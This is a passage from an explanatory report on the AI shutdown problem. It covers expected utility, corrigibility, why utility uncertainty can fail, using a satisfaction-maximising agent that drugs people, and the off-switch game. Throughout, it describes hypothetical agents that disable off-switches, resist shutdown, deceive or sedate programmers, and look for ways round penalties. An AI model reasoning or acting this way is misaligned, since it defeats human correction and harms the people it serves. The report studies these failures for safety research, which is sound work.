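# Utility uncertainty and shutdown: why an AI told to maximise human satisfaction could still resist being turned off

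## Utility functions, shutdown and the hope placed in uncertainty

The shutdown problem in AI safety research is how to design a capable artificial agent that shuts down on request and does not try to prevent or cause the request. It arises because, under the usual mathematical model of a rational agent, almost any such agent has a reason to keep itself running. One natural remedy, called utility uncertainty, is to leave the agent unsure of its own goal, so that it has to learn the goal from people and has a reason to take notice when they object.

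In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) rejected utility uncertainty as a remedy, giving the example of an agent that tries to maximise human satisfaction, drugs people and resists shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that a robot unsure of a human's utility does accept shutdown, provided the human is rational enough. Both papers model the machine as an expected utility maximiser.

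### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows for certain which outcome an action will bring. So it multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome, given the action, and adds up the results:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $A$ is the action, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest total.

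The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella scores 5, getting wet scores 0, and staying dry with free hands scores 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the same outcomes score 4, 2 and 8, their ranking is unchanged, but taking the umbrella now yields 4 and leaving it yields 4.4, so the agent leaves it.

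"The agent prefers to do X" means that X has the higher expected utility, and "the agent has an incentive to do X" means much the same. Neither phrase implies that the agent has feelings.

The AI researcher Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the usual argument for expecting a capable AI system to resemble this model. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors can exploit preferences like these. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself therefore has a reason to remove them, and in the limit it behaves like an expected utility maximiser.

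### Why a fixed goal favours staying switched on

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, so its utility function is 1 if it delivers the cup and 0 otherwise. There is a 10% chance that somebody switches the robot off on the way. The robot can remove this risk by disabling its off switch first, but doing so adds a 1% chance of spilling the coffee. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9 and disabling it has 0.99, so the robot disables it, even though its utility function contains no term for survival.

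Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a robot like this in the Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. On a later slide, Russell (2019) summarised the argument as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," a line that other papers often quote.

The argument predates the coffee example. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in 2008, listed self-protection among the "drives" of advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. Omohundro's example was a chess robot, which can't play chess once it is unplugged. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that a nine-year-old nephew follows the logic easily, while some adults in lecture audiences stood up red in the face to dispute it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*,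 made the point more general. For a wide range of goals that concern the future, an agent can do more to achieve them if it still exists, so even an agent that places no value on its own survival has an instrumental reason to survive. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge of the kind people feel, whereas most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return without having a drive to do it.

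The same reasoning applies to changing the agent's goal. *Corrigibility*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, uses the example of an agent that collects stamps. If somebody alters it to collect bottle caps, the future will contain fewer stamps, and the agent evaluates that future with its current function, which counts stamps. Telling the agent that its goal is a mistake does not help. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises a function U and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U\*. Switching to U\* still scores badly according to U, so the agent now has a reason to hide the discrepancy or persuade the programmers that they wanted U.

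Omohundro and Bostrom both note exceptions. An agent might discard part of its utility function if storing that part takes too many resources, or it might visibly commit to a new goal, such as retaliating against anyone who harms it. Bostrom also mentions a case closer to this report's subject, in which an agent might change its goals because other people have preferences about what those goals should be and the agent has reason to satisfy those preferences.

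Thorstad (2026) addresses roughly this point in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent with some goal G will not necessarily pursue survival, even though survival may well help it achieve G, because it may have other goals that conflict with survival, such as respect for human preferences. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the parallel objection about power, and adds that many of these arguments assume that AI systems have goals and optimise them.

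An expected utility maximiser's utility function covers everything the agent cares about, so the agent will comply with a human request to shut down only if that function gives compliance enough weight to make up for what the agent loses by stopping. The coffee robot's function gives compliance no weight. The default incentive to avoid shutdown is therefore a result about utility functions that give compliance little or no weight, and Thorstad is right that anyone who expects a particular AI system to have such a function needs to argue for it. Most people who work on the shutdown problem think such functions are easy to write by accident, as the coffee robot's designers did.

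### Corrigibility, and shutdown as its smallest case

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, they say, this has four parts:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least to notify the programmers of the breakage.
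4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as the system modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any new agent that it builds must be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues also want an agent to behave this way because it never has an incentive to resist in the first place. Adding a penalty for deception to a flawed goal doesn't achieve this. The agent still gains if the programmers hold false beliefs, so it has a reason to search for ways of influencing them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

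Correction can range from changing one line of code to replacing the whole goal, and a theory of all of it would be unwieldy. Shutdown is the crudest form. A single button can represent it, and it requires no agreement about what the better goal would be, yet the agent keeps all its reasons to resist. Soares and colleagues therefore treat it as the problem of corrigibility "in miniature". The button is a small formal model, and they stress that they do not expect anyone to install literal buttons on real agents because of this work.

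It is easy to make a simple program stop when somebody presses a button, but a sufficiently capable agent could consider ways to avoid shutdown, such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, persuading the programmers not to press it, or building a second agent that has no button. The paper therefore sets five requirements for a utility function. It must give the agent a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button, no reason to prevent the press, and no reason to cause it. It must give the agent a reason to build successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should maximise the function that the programmers first wrote for it. The paper, published in 2015, identifies no function that meets all five requirements.

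The agent is forbidden to cause the button press because an agent that scored very highly for shutting down might deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. Thorstad drops this requirement, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. Every version still requires ordinary competence, because otherwise a machine that does nothing would trivially solve the problem.

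### Holding probabilities over goals

The agents discussed so far each have one fixed utility function. An agent with utility uncertainty instead has several candidate utility functions. It assigns a probability to each and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in.

The revision follows Bayes' rule. For example, a household robot might consider two hypotheses, that its owner prefers coffee and that its owner prefers tea, and give each a starting probability, or prior, of 0.5. One morning it sees the owner make coffee. Suppose that people who prefer coffee make it on 90% of mornings, and people who prefer tea make it on 30%. The robot multiplies each prior by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, which gives 0.45 for coffee and 0.15 for tea. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which serve as the priors for the next observation.

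Each hypothesis comes with its own utility function:

| | Utility if the owner prefers coffee | Utility if the owner prefers tea | Expected utility before the observation | Expected utility after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bring tea | 4 | 10 | 7 | 5.5 |

Before the observation the robot brings tea, and afterwards it brings coffee. Its behaviour has changed without anybody rewriting its program.

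The robot's permanent objective is to do well according to its owner's utility function, whatever that turns out to be, and its evidence bears only on which function that is. As Russell points out in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, nobody wants a robot that watches its owner at breakfast and comes to want coffee for itself. The programmers have to specify the learning rule, which consists of the hypothesis space (the set of candidate functions that get any probability at all), the prior, and how observations count for or against each candidate.

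Uncertainty about the goal makes no difference if the agent can never learn more. Before its observation, the robot in the table acts just like a robot that is certain coffee is worth 6 and tea is worth 7. Russell offers this equivalence as one reason why AI researchers long neglected uncertainty about goals. The equivalence no longer holds once the robot can get more evidence. If it can ask the owner first, and the owner answers truthfully, it brings the right drink and scores 10 in either case, compared with 7 for its best guess, so asking is worth 3. A robot already certain what each drink is worth would gain nothing by asking.

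### Why uncertainty looks like the answer

When the human reaches for the off-switch, the robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee treats this as an obstacle. If the robot's objective is instead to serve a human whose preferences it only partly knows, the same action is strong evidence that it is doing something wrong, because people do not usually stop a machine that is doing what they want. It might, for example, be about to cook the cat without knowing that the human would object. If so, stopping is the better outcome by the robot's own objective, and it would have chosen to stop itself had it known.

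Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the reasoning from the robot's point of view. If the human lets the action go ahead, the action must be good for the human, and the robot gets to carry it out. If the human switches the robot off, the action must have been bad, and it is good that it did not happen. The robot therefore loses nothing by leaving the switch in working order, and may avoid a serious mistake. The argument applies to shutdown by a person who has reasons, since a shutdown caused by lightning, for example, would carry no information about what anybody wants.

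Russell concludes in *Scientific American* that such a robot "actually benefits from being switched off" and so has a positive incentive to keep the switch intact. That incentive comes from the robot's uncertainty. The design doesn't rely on a penalty term that the robot could evade, or on another mechanism to suppress a hidden incentive to resist, so it appears to meet the toaster standard. It also appears to improve as machines become more capable. A cleverer machine with a fixed and faulty objective finds cleverer ways to do damage, which Russell sums up on another set of slides as "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" If the machine is instead uncertain about its objective, it uses its greater intelligence to work out what people want, so a better AI should produce a better outcome.

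The proposal also fits a familiar idea of good judgement, in which someone who knows that their own judgement is unreliable lets a better-informed person stop them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe the agents they hope for as ones that "reason as if they are incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways". A probability distribution over goals seems the obvious way to express that attitude formally. The attitude need not wear off, since Russell expects that a machine may keep learning about human values without ever reaching complete certainty.

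This would spare the programmers from having to write down a perfect goal on the first attempt, which nobody knows how to do. They would only need to notice when the machine was doing something alarming and tell it so, which is what the programmers in the 2015 example are counting on.

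## The satisfaction agent and its choice of drugs

Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who build an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. The agent doesn't know at the start what satisfies people and has to learn it. The programmers think this is safe because they can tell the agent they are dissatisfied if it behaves in an alarming way. Soares and colleagues expect the agent to end up drugging people. It would have an incentive to learn whether opiates, such as morphine, or stimulants, such as amphetamines, give people more internal satisfaction, but it would resist any attempt to stop the drugging by turning it off.

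Soares and colleagues give the example two sentences in their 2015 paper and call it "overly simplistic". It illustrates their claim that an agent with utility uncertainty may appear to change its preferences as it learns, but will not let the programmers correct a mistake in the learning rule. In this example, the mistake was choosing satisfaction as what the agent learns about. The programmers' complaints can change the agent's beliefs about what satisfies people, but they can't make it pursue something other than satisfaction.

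The Arbital article on corrigibility describes an agent that tries to maximise the internal happiness of all humans but is uncertain what that means. It has narrowed the possibilities down to two hypotheses, one that a certain opiate gives people the greatest possible pleasure and the other that a certain stimulant does. The agent starts giving people opiates, and when they resist, it "updates" and gives them stimulants instead. As the operators expected, their objections change the agent's behaviour, but it still resists when they try to turn it off. The article attributes this to "an impoverished hypothesis space", meaning that the agent is considering too few candidate goals.

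### Doubt about the means and doubt about the goal

In the 2015 wording, the agent has one fixed goal but doesn't know which drug produces more satisfaction. This is uncertainty about a fact, like that of a coffee robot that doesn't know which route to the café is quicker. On this reading, the example has only one utility function, so it doesn't involve utility uncertainty as defined in the previous section. A defender of utility uncertainty could fairly object that Soares and colleagues have tested a different design.

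The Arbital wording comes closer to utility uncertainty, because this agent is unsure what happiness means. Taken literally, its two hypotheses are still about what the drugs cause, but we can easily restate them as claims about the goal. Satisfaction could be the calm contentment that opiates bring or the alert elation that stimulants bring. Brain scans could show which drug produces which state, but not which state the agent should produce, so it has to work that out from what people say and do. The agent then has two candidate utility functions, which is utility uncertainty in the full sense.

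The agent resists shutdown whether its probabilities concern the effects of a drug or the meaning of satisfaction, because the expected utility calculation is the same. If drugging people scores higher than shutting down in every case the agent considers possible, it also scores higher in any weighted average of those cases.

The two readings differ in how the programmers could have avoided the problem. An agent with a fixed goal of satisfaction only gets better at drugging people as its evidence improves, so the programmers would have had to choose another goal. An agent that is unsure of its goal might have behaved well if its hypothesis space had contained a better goal.

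### The example in numbers

Neither source gives figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the right drug yields 100, the wrong drug yields 40, and shutdown yields 10, because people would go back to their ordinary lives and satisfactions. The agent initially assigns each drug a 0.5 probability of being the right one. Either drug then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70.

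The agent tries opiates and people protest. Suppose the chance of a protest is 20% if opiates are the right drug and 60% if stimulants are. With a prior probability of 0.5 for each drug, the joint probabilities are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for opiates and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for stimulants. Dividing each by their sum, 0.4, gives posterior probabilities of 0.25 for opiates and 0.75 for stimulants.

| | Value if opiates are right | Value if stimulants are right | Expected value before the protest | Expected value after it |
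|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give opiates | 100 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Give stimulants | 40 | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Shut down | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent has more to lose from being turned off after it switches to stimulants, though anyone watching might conclude that it is taking people's wishes into account. The protest helped it find a better plan, so it now gains 75 by staying on, up from 60 before the protest. It would disable the off-switch if doing so lowered its score by less than 75. If disabling the switch lowered its score by 5, for example, it would end up with 80 instead of 10.

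The agent also has an incentive to listen. Suppose it can try opiates briefly without reducing satisfaction and see how people react. There is a 40% chance that people protest, in which case its best option is worth 85. There is a 60% chance that they don't, which raises the probability that opiates are right to two thirds and makes them worth 80. Its expected value is 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 80 = 82, compared with 70 if it could not observe the reaction, so the feedback is worth 12 to the agent. An engineer who tested only whether the agent responds to feedback would find that it does, but would not learn what it does when someone tries to turn it off.

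If people then protest against stimulants as well, and the same percentages apply with the drugs reversed, the second protest cancels the first and returns the agent to 50/50, with each drug worth 70. Further protests can make it switch between the two drugs but can never make it stop, because even the wrong drug scores 40, while shutdown scores 10.

### A candidate that favours leaving people alone

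Now add a third candidate, "leave people alone". If it is correct, drugging people yields −100 and shutdown still yields 10. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent gives this candidate after the first protest, and let the two drug candidates share the rest in the same 25/75 proportion as before. Then

$$EU(\text{stimulants}) = 85(1-q) - 100q = 85 - 185q$$

Shutdown is better when this falls below 10, which happens when $q$ is greater than 75/185, or about 40.5%. So the agent can prefer shutdown without being convinced that drugging is wrong. The threshold is lower if drugging would be worse. If it yielded −1,000 under the third candidate, a probability of about 7% would be enough.

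The agent can end up shutting itself down even if it initially gives the third candidate a probability well below the threshold. Suppose it starts with 10% on the third candidate and 45% on each drug candidate, and suppose that people who want to be left alone protest 90% of the time, whichever drug they get. After a protest against opiates, the third candidate rises to 20%, opiates fall to 20% and stimulants rise to 60%. Stimulants are now worth 48, so the agent tries them. After a protest against stimulants, the third candidate rises to about 43% and the other two are at about 29% each. Both drugs are now worth about −3, so the agent shuts itself down.

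Between the two protests, however, the agent still prefers stimulants to shutdown by 38. If the programmers tried to switch it off then, it would resist unless it saw some value in leaving the decision to them. The off-switch game formalises this possibility.

The result is very different if the third candidate starts at zero. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general rule for learning a goal from human behaviour, and like every use of Bayes' rule it has the form

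$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r)\,P(r)$$

Here $r$ is a candidate goal (a "reward function"), $c$ is what the person chose to do, and $P(r)$ is the prior. If $P(r)$ is zero, the product is zero for every $c$. The two-drug agent gives "leave people alone" a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero no matter how many people protest or how often. If the prior were one in a million instead, the agent would shut down after fourteen protests, provided that people protest against each drug in turn and each protest counts as independent evidence.

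Programmers might never notice that they had set a prior to zero, because leaving the possibility that people want to be left alone off the list has the same effect as writing "people do not want to be left alone" into the code.

This also happens with real robots. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a person pushing a robot arm towards the table because they want the cup it is carrying kept low. The robot's candidate goals don't include distance from the table. Existing methods, even those that track uncertainty, assume that one of the candidates is correct and use the push to infer which.

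Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot should also estimate how well each of its candidate goals explains what the person does. They represent this with a number, β. At β = 0 the person seems to act at random, and as β grows the person seems to pursue the goal more exactly. If the estimate of β is low for every candidate, the robot has reason to think that its list is missing something.

The two-drug agent could use a check like this. Whichever drug is right, the chance that people protest against both is only 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, and the chance of this happening ten times in a row is less than one in a billion. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this poor fit, because it only compares the two candidates with each other, and they fit equally badly. A measure of overall fit would reveal it.

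Detecting the problem doesn't make the agent stop, though. If it concludes that it can't make sense of the protests, it may give them less weight, which still leaves each drug worth about 70 and shutdown 10. The programmers would have to specify in advance that the agent should be cautious when the fit is poor. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may mistake a goal missing from its candidates for slight noise in the person's behaviour, especially when it has a rich set of candidates and one of them roughly explains each input. Their experiments covered only motion planning with a small number of possible goals.

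### What a complaint means to the agent

The programmers' plan depends on what the agent does when they say "we are dissatisfied, stop". In the calculations so far the agent has used complaints as evidence about its goal. Jeon and colleagues show how far this idea can go. They treat corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off as choices that reveal what people want. Somebody who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that they prefer a future in which it stops to the one it was about to bring about. They model the chance of this choice as

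$$P(\text{off} \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\text{off})}}{e^{\beta r(\text{off})} + e^{\beta r(\text{on})}}$$

where $r(\text{off})$ and $r(\text{on})$ are the values of the two futures and β is again a measure of how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose a programmer lunges for the switch while the agent is giving people opiates. With β at about 0.023, the formula gives this a probability of 1/9 if opiates are the right drug and 1/3 if they are the wrong one. The ratio is three to one, the same as for a protest, so the agent again changes to stimulants. Both drugs score above 10 under either candidate, so a sensible person would have left the agent running. The agent therefore treats the lunge as a mistake that still carries information about which drug is right. Jeon and colleagues say that a robot switched off in a panic should infer that whatever it was about to do has "a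 tragically low reward". The two-drug agent can't draw that conclusion because none of its candidates gives drugging a low value.

A complaint also means that somebody is dissatisfied, which lowers the total the agent is trying to maximise. The agent can fix the problem, or it can change the person so that they stop minding it. For example, it could sedate the programmers, since it is already handing out opiates. If only the programmers are complaining, the agent may not need to respond at all, because a dozen unhappy people hardly affect a total that covers more than eight billion.

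*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes a 2011 passage by Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, about an attempt to make an AI check its own code against its programmers' wishes. Yudkowsky argued that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code might find it easier to rewire their brains than to change the code. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult the programmers before it acts would rewire them first. That is a fair question about a machine that needs permission before doing anything, but the satisfaction agent has no such requirement and treats the programmers' approval as one more quantity to increase.

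The programmers meant "stop" as an order. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguished a command, which the speaker expects to be followed simply because they want it, from counsel, which comes with reasons. An employee ordered to stop work may think the manager is wrong and stop anyway. The satisfaction agent treats "stop" more like counsel whose reasons it has to guess. It infers what the word implies about satisfaction, adjusts its estimates, and goes on doing whatever scores highest.

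In principle, the agent could learn to follow orders if one of its candidate goals were that people want it to obey when they say stop, even when disobeying would leave them better off. Complaints could then raise the probability of that candidate. But the programmers left it out because they assumed that expressing dissatisfaction would be enough. They could instead build obedience directly into the utility function. In the running example, obeying would have to be worth more than the 75 the agent gives up. Giving obedience too much value would create the opposite problem described earlier, in which the agent deliberately alarms people so that they will shut it down.

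### Whether "satisfaction" was just the wrong word

Many readers will feel that the programmers picked a silly goal, and people had warned about such goals long before 2015. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Hibbard also warned against reducing those values to a single number such as average happiness, which a machine could raise by letting unhappy people die. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* accepts this, but argues that the training examples don't determine which of the two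 count as smiles. Bostrom called unforeseen solutions like these "perverse instantiations" because they satisfy a goal as worded but not as intended. In the book excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy hides its plan until nobody can stop it, then puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

Hibbard had already answered a version of the drug example in a 2003 mailing-list exchange. Yudkowsky wrote that a happiness goal "gets satisfied by euphoride", an imaginary euphoria drug. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind would associate happiness with family life, freedom and meaningful work, and would count drug addiction as unhappiness, much as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich set of values about its mother. Hibbard thus expects a capable learner to find the third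 candidate by itself, which could happen if the learning rule leaves the meaning of happiness open. If the rule instead fixes happiness as a particular signal, such as a pattern of smiles or brain activity, the agent will use what it learns about families and freedom only to judge how well they produce that signal, and it will prefer drugs if drugs produce more of it.

Another response is to keep the goal and forbid the drugs. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* applies this to an AI that maximises human happiness. When the AI plans to give people heroin, the programmers add a penalty for heroin, and it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and it starts to research a new one. They penalise any forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans to build a separate machine for the job, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After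 a penalty for that too, the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the rubbish, and all seems well until it becomes too capable for anyone to edit. It then notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates. As with the penalty for deception in the previous section, the AI still has a reason to look for a way round each ban.

So the programmers might change the goal itself. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test several goals by asking what an extremely powerful and literal-minded machine would do with each. A machine told to minimise suffering would kill everyone painlessly. One told to satisfy people's desires might find it easier to rewire people so that all they want is to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm explain that individual people have inconsistent desires, which no possible world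 could satisfy, and that different people's desires conflict. Changing the desires removes both difficulties.

Life satisfaction, a person's own judgement of how their life is going as a whole, is a better measure in the original example. Somebody can feel pleasure from a drug and still judge that addiction has ruined their life, so opiates might score badly. But the judgement depends on the person's standards, and the agent can change those. Replacing the two drugs with "persuade people to expect very little" and "persuade people that they already have everything", while keeping the same values, gives the same result. The agent would find out which kind of persuasion works better and would resist anyone who tried to stop the persuasion.

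In 2004, Hibbard proposed instead that expressions of human agreement should help define happiness. *Magical Categories* objects that a machine might then mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

Informed approval, meaning what people would approve of if they understood the consequences, is harder to dismiss. Someone who is heavily drugged, or whom the agent has deceived, doesn't give informed approval. What people say they want can also be unreliable. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore favour goals based on what people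 would want if they knew more and had thought it through.

An agent that maximised informed approval would shut down whenever it was confident enough that informed people would want it to. It would have something like the third candidate from the start, and complaints could raise that candidate's probability. This is an improvement, so the choice of goal does matter to the example.

But the programmers still have to define "informed". Suppose they define an informed person as one who has read the agent's own account of its plans. The agent can then write an account that wins people over, which is one of the ways it can bias what it learns. When the programmers find out and object, the agent may discount their objection because they haven't read the account. If they have read it and still object, the agent can treat them as a small minority. The programmers would like to change the definition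 of "informed", but by the current definition, that change would mean a large loss of approval. Muehlhauser and Helm list similar open questions, including which method should work out what people would want, whose values it should start from, and whether different people's values would converge.

Replacing "satisfaction" with a better word can therefore stop the agent from drugging people, and can lead it to choose shutdown in many cases where it should. But it doesn't give the programmers a way to correct the agent if the new word is also wrong. Soares and colleagues made this point, and it holds for every substitution tried here. How often it matters in practice depends on how good the definition is.

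### Telling the agent that it has made a mistake

Loosemore thinks stories of this kind are incoherent. In his view, they work only if the machine replies "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a design error which makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example. Any capable system would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its calculations short. Loosemore doubts that it could know all this and still treat its conclusions as beyond question.

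The satisfaction agent could agree with everything Loosemore says about its fallibility. It might recheck its estimates of what each drug does and test the doses again. It can also correctly believe that the programmers intended something else, but this has no bearing on what it should do, because its only two candidate utility functions both favour drugs. An agent will want to correct beliefs about the world that are wrong by its own standards, but it will correct the standards themselves only if the learning rule gives it a reason to.

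Loosemore's argument works better as advice to designers. An agent that took seriously the possibility of an error in its own goal would give some probability to candidate goals its programmers had not thought of, and in the running example one in a million was enough. Loosemore expects this sort of caution from systems in which many weak constraints together determine behaviour, with no single explicit goal that could be wrong. Human minds, the only general intelligences in existence when the paper appeared, work more like that, as Loosemore points out. Nobody has yet shown how to put a useful probability on "some goal that is not on the list", since the agent also needs to know how good each of its actions would be under that goal.

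A commenter named Paul raises a different objection beneath Arbital's article on unblocked strategies. He argues that any design that pursues an explicitly defined goal, with patches for the bad cases, "looks totally doomed" for many reasons. Sensible researchers therefore won't build one, and its failures are weak evidence about the designs they will build. The objection also applies to the satisfaction agent, which Soares and colleagues presented as a toy example. As a counterexample, this example refutes the idea that utility uncertainty is enough by itself to make an agent accept shutdown, but it can't show that every uncertain agent resists.

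The agents in the off-switch game have a different objective from the satisfaction agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the proof that they accept shutdown assumes an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility function, and giving an AI that aim is a difficult open problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the agent must correctly model humans as the source of its objective. The satisfaction agent has no such model. Its programmers chose its objective before switching it on, and it treats people as the place where satisfaction occurs and as a source of evidence about how to produce more of it.

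## The off-switch game: when uncertainty does make an agent accept shutdown

The off-switch game is a small model of a machine that, unlike the satisfaction agent, tries to maximise a human's utility function without knowing what that function is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the game to work out whether such a machine would disable its off-switch.

### Working for somebody else's utility function

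The machine comes from a more general model called the assistance game. The same four researchers defined it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A human and a robot act in a shared world, step by step. At each step both see the current state $s$, the human chooses an action $a^H$ and the robot chooses an action $a^R$. Both then receive the same reward,

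$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows $\theta$ from the start. The robot has only a prior over its possible values, which it updates as it watches what the human does. Since the payoffs are identical, the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, although nobody wrote either aim into the reward.

An example from the 2016 paper shows how this teaching works. A human values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A human with $\theta = 0.49$ very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to this human and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot could then tell only that $\theta$ is below one half. If it had thought all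 values equally likely beforehand, it would now expect $\theta$ to be about 0.25 and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this human. If the human makes one of each instead, the human loses 0.02 but shows the robot that the two are nearly equal in value, so the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell reduces the design to three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The satisfaction agent breaks the first principle because its programmers made satisfaction its objective instead of people's preferences. Russell also compares the design to an employer's problem of getting an employee to act in the employer's interest. The robot is an easier case in one respect, since it has no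 interests of its own.

Assistance games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally while tracking only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$, which greatly reduces the computation needed, but solving the game still takes a lot of computation. For years researchers tried the framework only in simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied it to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, and the trained assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn near-optimal behaviour in one version of the game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) looks for strategies a robot could compute while running, because full planning is still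 too slow for that.

### The robot's three moves

The off-switch game reduces the problem to one decision. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, where being switched off is worth 0. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it, because people can't write down their utility functions correctly. Even a robot that knew the human's tastes perfectly might be unsure of $U$ if the human knew a fact about the situation that the robot didn't.

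The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off-switch. This is worth $U$.
- It can defer, which means telling the human what it would like to do and waiting. If the human switches it off, the result is worth 0. If the human lets it go ahead, the result is worth $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Let $\pi(U)$ be the chance that the human allows an action of value $U$. Deferring then has an expected value of $E[\pi(U)U]$, where $E$ stands for the average over the robot's own probabilities. Without the human's help, the best the robot can do is to act if $E[U]$ is above 0 and to switch itself off if it is below. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference:

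$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)U] - \max(E[U], 0)$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the robot does best by deferring. If it is negative, the robot does better by acting at once or switching itself off. If it is zero, deferring is as good as the better of those two options.

Suppose the switch operates at random, letting the robot carry on with a fixed probability $p$ whatever $U$ is. Deferring is then worth $p \times E[U]$. This is never more than the better of switching itself off, worth 0, and acting immediately, worth $E[U]$, so the robot never gains by leaving the switch in place. It can have a positive incentive to do so only if the human's decision is connected to the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard Soares and colleagues' version of the shutdown problem as essentially this random case, and they note that the earlier work achieved at best an agent that was indifferent to its switch.

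### Theorem 1

Now suppose that the human is rational, in the sense of allowing the action whenever $U$ is zero or more and pressing the switch whenever $U$ is negative. Then $\pi(U)U$ equals $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the same as $\max(U, 0)$. The incentive becomes

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

For any $U$, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0, so its average is at least as large as both $E[U]$ and 0. This means $\Delta$ is never negative, and a robot facing a rational human never does worse by deferring. That result is the first half of Theorem 1.

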